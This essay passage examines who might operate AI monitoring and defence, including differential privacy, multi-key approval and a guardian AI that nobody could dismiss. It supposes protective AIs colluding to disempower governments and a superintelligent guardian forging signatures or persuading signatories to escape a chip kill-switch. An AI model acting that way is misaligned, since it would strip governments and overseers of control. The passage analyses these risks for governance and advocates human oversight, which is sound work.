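Bostrom worries mostly about what states might do with surveillance. Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, argued in 2026 on her blog Planned Obsolescence that the state could come to depend on a company. She expects people will increasingly need AI to protect them from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already need AI to find and patch flaws quickly enough. Later, auditors might need it to detect subtle fraud, and police might need it to stop assassinations by drone.

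If the protective systems were misaligned, they might cooperate against the people relying on them. Cotra considers a case in which American and Chinese military AIs, despite having different aims, join forces to disempower both governments. She thinks the situation would be precarious even if every system were loyal to its developer.

The leading companies are now only months apart. But if AI made research ten times as fast, a three-month lead would be worth 30 months of progress at the old pace, and there might be no other AI able to defend against the leader's. We might then have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". If the leading company had trained its AI to obey its chief executive, the police and the army would be depending on AIs that Cotra compares to foreign double agents.

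Keeping several companies about equally advanced would help, but a tighter race leaves each of them less time for safety. Cotra is therefore more interested in two legal requirements. Companies would have to sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants to buy it. They would also have to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop anyone from secretly training a model to do otherwise. A third party would have to verify compliance with both requirements.

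The gap between internal and public models already exists. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) cites a report that some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI question whether certain internal models could ever be released safely. Such models are also a problem for Cotra's sales rule, under which criminals could have bought Mythos as soon as Anthropic started using it. Defenders would not have had the head start that Project Glasswing gave them.

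Anthropic and OpenAI require users to be approved for access to their strongest security models. This keeps the models from many attackers, but it also lets a company decide whose networks get the best protection. The company might have to rule on an application from a competitor or a foreign government, and Hugging Face's trouble with hosted models shows that a legitimate defender can be left without help in an emergency. An outside body could set the criteria for access and hear appeals, which would reduce the company's power without making the models available to everyone.

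Training models to obey the law would protect a government against a disloyal company, but it would not protect citizens against a government that changes the law. It also leaves open which country's law a model should follow when it defends a network that spans several.

### Decentralised defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants protection that doesn't depend on a central guardian. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he proposed speeding up work on technologies that favour defence over attack. He calls this approach "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. His examples include better air filtering, vaccines, secure software and tools that help people judge information for themselves. He reported that in nine polls of his social media followers, most respondents preferred delaying highly advanced AI by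 ten years to letting one group monopolise it.

OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* similarly describes a future with broadly distributed power as safer and calls for a "resilience ecosystem" with wide participation.

Decentralised defence works best when protection doesn't depend on knowing who the attacker is. An air filter removes a virus whether it came from a laboratory or an animal, and a patched software flaw is closed to every intruder. These defences don't require anyone to collect data about citizens, and if one defender fails or turns malicious, the others still have their own protection.

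Monitoring by each organisation separately works less well against attacks that look harmless from any one place. Suppose an intruder tries three passwords at each of 2,000 water companies. A rule that flags ten failed logins in a minute would not fire at any of them, but a centre with all their records would see 6,000 failed logins from one source. Similarly, someone could divide an order for a dangerous gene among ten DNA companies, each of which would see only a harmless fragment.

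The companies could share only the addresses behind failed logins, or use encryption to find matching DNA orders without revealing the rest, so they may not need to pool all their data. OpenAI and Hugging Face did something similar when they traced the July attack. But the companies still have to agree on a common format, and somebody has to make sure the less careful ones take part, so this decentralised defence would not be entirely voluntary.

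Buterin and Bostrom differ most on whether defence can win. If good filters and vaccines can stop any engineered virus, nobody needs to watch every amateur biologist. Bostrom thinks some destructive technologies might keep their advantage however far defence advances, and Buterin's d/acc has no remedy for those. Neither can show in advance whether defence will be able to overcome the next dangerous technology.

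### Monitoring that reveals less

Monitoring that needs sensitive data can still limit what people learn from it. Forethought suggests AI arms inspectors that could check whether a country was keeping a treaty without leaking its other secrets. At a DNA company, such an inspector could read every order and report only which orders, if any, broke the rules, so the authorities would learn nothing about the company's other customers.

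Innocent people would still lose privacy when the inspector made a mistake. If it read a million orders a year and flagged 0.1% of the harmless ones, investigators would see about 1,000 harmless orders, some of which might reveal a patient's illness or an unpublished invention. An intruder could also steal the orders while the inspector was reading them.

Deleting each order after inspection would reduce that danger, but nobody could then audit the cases the inspector had dismissed. One compromise is to keep a random sample. If auditors reviewed 3,000 of 10 million dismissed cases, people would see only 0.03% of them.

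Aggregate reports give totals and trends instead of individual cases. In 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a tool that produces such reports by using a model to summarise users' conversations, group similar ones and hide groups that are too small. Anthropic's safety staff can trace suspicious groups back to accounts, so users' privacy also depends on who has permission to do that.

A stricter method, *differential privacy*, adds random noise to a report so that including or removing any one person's data changes the probability of any possible report by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε means more privacy. An alarm based only on the report has the same limit. For an attacker who acts alone, this means:

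detection rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate

If ε is 0.1 and the alarm goes off on 1% of days without an attacker, it can go off on at most about 1.1% of days with one. The report is therefore almost useless for finding a lone attacker, who gets the same protection as everyone else. For a group of k people, the alarm rate can rise by a factor of up to e^(kε), which is about 55 for 40 people, so the alarm could go off on up to 55% of the days when all 40 were active. Aggregate reports can help detect a large campaign but not Bostrom's lone bomb-maker.

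Aggregate reports can also expose groups, even when they name nobody. For example, a factory owner could learn a lot from a report that many workers at the factory are asking about strikes. Privacy also weakens as reports accumulate. In differential privacy, ε limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any given result. Thirty daily reports with an ε of 0.1 each can have a combined ε of 3, which allows one person's data to change that probability by a factor of about 20.

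With either method, someone can change the rules. After a software update, an inspector built to look for bomb-making could use the same data to look for protest leaders. Bostrom's partial remedy, "structured transparency", would require several independent parties to approve the system's operation. Each decision-maker would see only the information they legitimately needed.

Suppose five parties hold keys to the system, and each has a 10% chance of agreeing to an abuse and a 10% chance of being unreachable in an emergency, all independently. If all five must agree, the chance of abuse is 0.001%, but the system will fail to start in 41% of emergencies. If any three are enough, both figures are about 0.9%. But if one president appoints all five, they may well agree to the same abuse, and extra keys will add little protection.

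### Comparing the possible operators

No operator combines good access with strong reasons to be honest and someone able to punish it.

| Operator | What it can see | What might lead it astray | Who can hold it to account |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Use of its own models, including unreleased ones | It loses money and reputation by reporting its own failures | Regulators, courts and customers |
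| Government | Whatever the law lets it collect or makes companies report | It may spy on critics or protect favoured companies | Legislature, courts and voters, where they are independent |
| International body | Whatever member states let it inspect | Rival members may block or delay its work | Member states, but seldom the public directly |
| Independent group | Public data and whatever others choose to show it | It needs funding and further invitations | Funders, and anyone who can check its published work |

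A government can pass laws to improve its access, but for now it depends heavily on what companies report. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), the EU's code of practice gives companies two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's law allows 72 hours to report safety incidents.

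The US government also tests AI models, through the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but the centre's independence is in doubt. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. In November, two former officials said the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

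Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has had no permanent leader since a director resigned after a few months, and his predecessor lasted only days.

Nobody has shown that the White House changed a finding, but outsiders would have little chance of noticing if it did, because the centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. If a government runs a monitoring AI, a legal duty to publish the AI's error rates and any changes to its rules would probably protect its independence more than its position within the government would.

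China plans to handle AI risks through its existing emergency system. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping called for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response for AI. The national emergency plan now lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Official guidance issued that September follows the country's usual four phases of prevention, early warning, response and recovery. It sets four levels of severity and recommends automatic real-time monitoring of AI models' inputs and outputs.

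Zhang and colleagues find that China's rules mainly target harmful content and security problems, not catastrophes. They want the government to make developers decide in advance which dangerous abilities would trigger which safeguards. A voluntary Chinese framework already does something similar, with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" that can stop a model's release.

One advantage of China's plan is that officials already know who does what in an emergency. But China also requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and software that reads every prompt to find cyberattacks could find political dissent just as easily. Such a system could be used this way in any country, but countries differ in whether a court or a newspaper could find out and stop it.

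An international body could reassure countries that don't trust one another's monitoring, but it would need their permission to inspect. North Korea expelled international nuclear inspectors in 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty weeks later. Cooperation on AI is at an earlier stage. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It also found clear gaps in cross-border information sharing.

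Independent groups such as METR depend on companies for access, and a company can decline to invite them back after a critical review. A sensible division of labour would have companies watch their own models, since only they can see everything the models do. Independent groups would test that monitoring under a legal right of access, and a government would have the power to act on the results. This arrangement would not cover open-weight models that criminals run privately, so the people defending each network would have to watch for those.

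### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should keep the final say. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that once AI is demonstrably better at preventing disasters, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical.

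Mills attributed a similar view to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, Amodei said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical" cases over to AI, and that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. But he also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

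Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future, and elsewhere called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". His colleague Dean Ball said it was extraordinarily common for people in AI safety circles to expect a handover, though he added that not everyone there thinks it would be good.

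Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He opposes letting AI govern society but accepts that it may complete whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also said it may make sense to slow or stop some uses, including AI that builds more powerful AI without enough human supervision. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

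*Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with Amodei. Axios told Castro that it stood by Mills's report, which it had published. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks.

All the executives in the exchange publicly oppose government by AI, but they haven't settled where a task ends and government begins. An AI that suspends a contractor's account is performing a task, but one that decides which research laboratories may operate is governing, even if its makers call that threat prevention. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that people could lose control without any formal handover, because they would no longer understand the systems that run finance, politics and science.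 A government would lose control in much the same way if it acted on every alert because nobody could assess them.

### Authority that nobody could withdraw

The comparison with self-driving cars doesn't hold for the 2024 guardian AI. People tried self-driving cars on a few streets and could take them off the road after an accident. Nobody could test a permanent guardian this way, because by definition it has authority over the whole world. The guardian also clearly falls on the government side of Amodei's line. He wrote that society should never sacrifice self-determination for "efficiency or security", and the guardian's sole purpose is security.

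A simple calculation shows how much the power to dismiss a guardian could be worth. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.2% without a guardian and 0.1% with one, but there is a 5% chance that the guardian has a flaw that proves just as catastrophic. After T years, the guardian has improved humanity's chance of survival only if:

0.95 × 0.999^T > 0.998^T

That takes about 51 years. If people could detect the flaw and dismiss the guardian in time in four out of five such cases, it would take about ten. These figures are invented, and nobody has a tested way to estimate the real ones, which is a reason not to make an irreversible choice.

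Being able to dismiss the guardian also creates a risk, because an attacker or a reckless government could try to switch it off before acting. Requiring several independent bodies to agree would make that harder. The guardian's authority could also expire unless those bodies renew it. In 2025 Buterin suggested, as a fallback, that industrial-scale AI chips should stop working unless three international bodies signed an approval every week. A guardian running on such chips would stop working if any of the three refused to sign. But this protection would fail if the guardian could forge the signatures, persuade the signatories or build chips without the lock, and a fully superintelligent guardian might be able to do all three.
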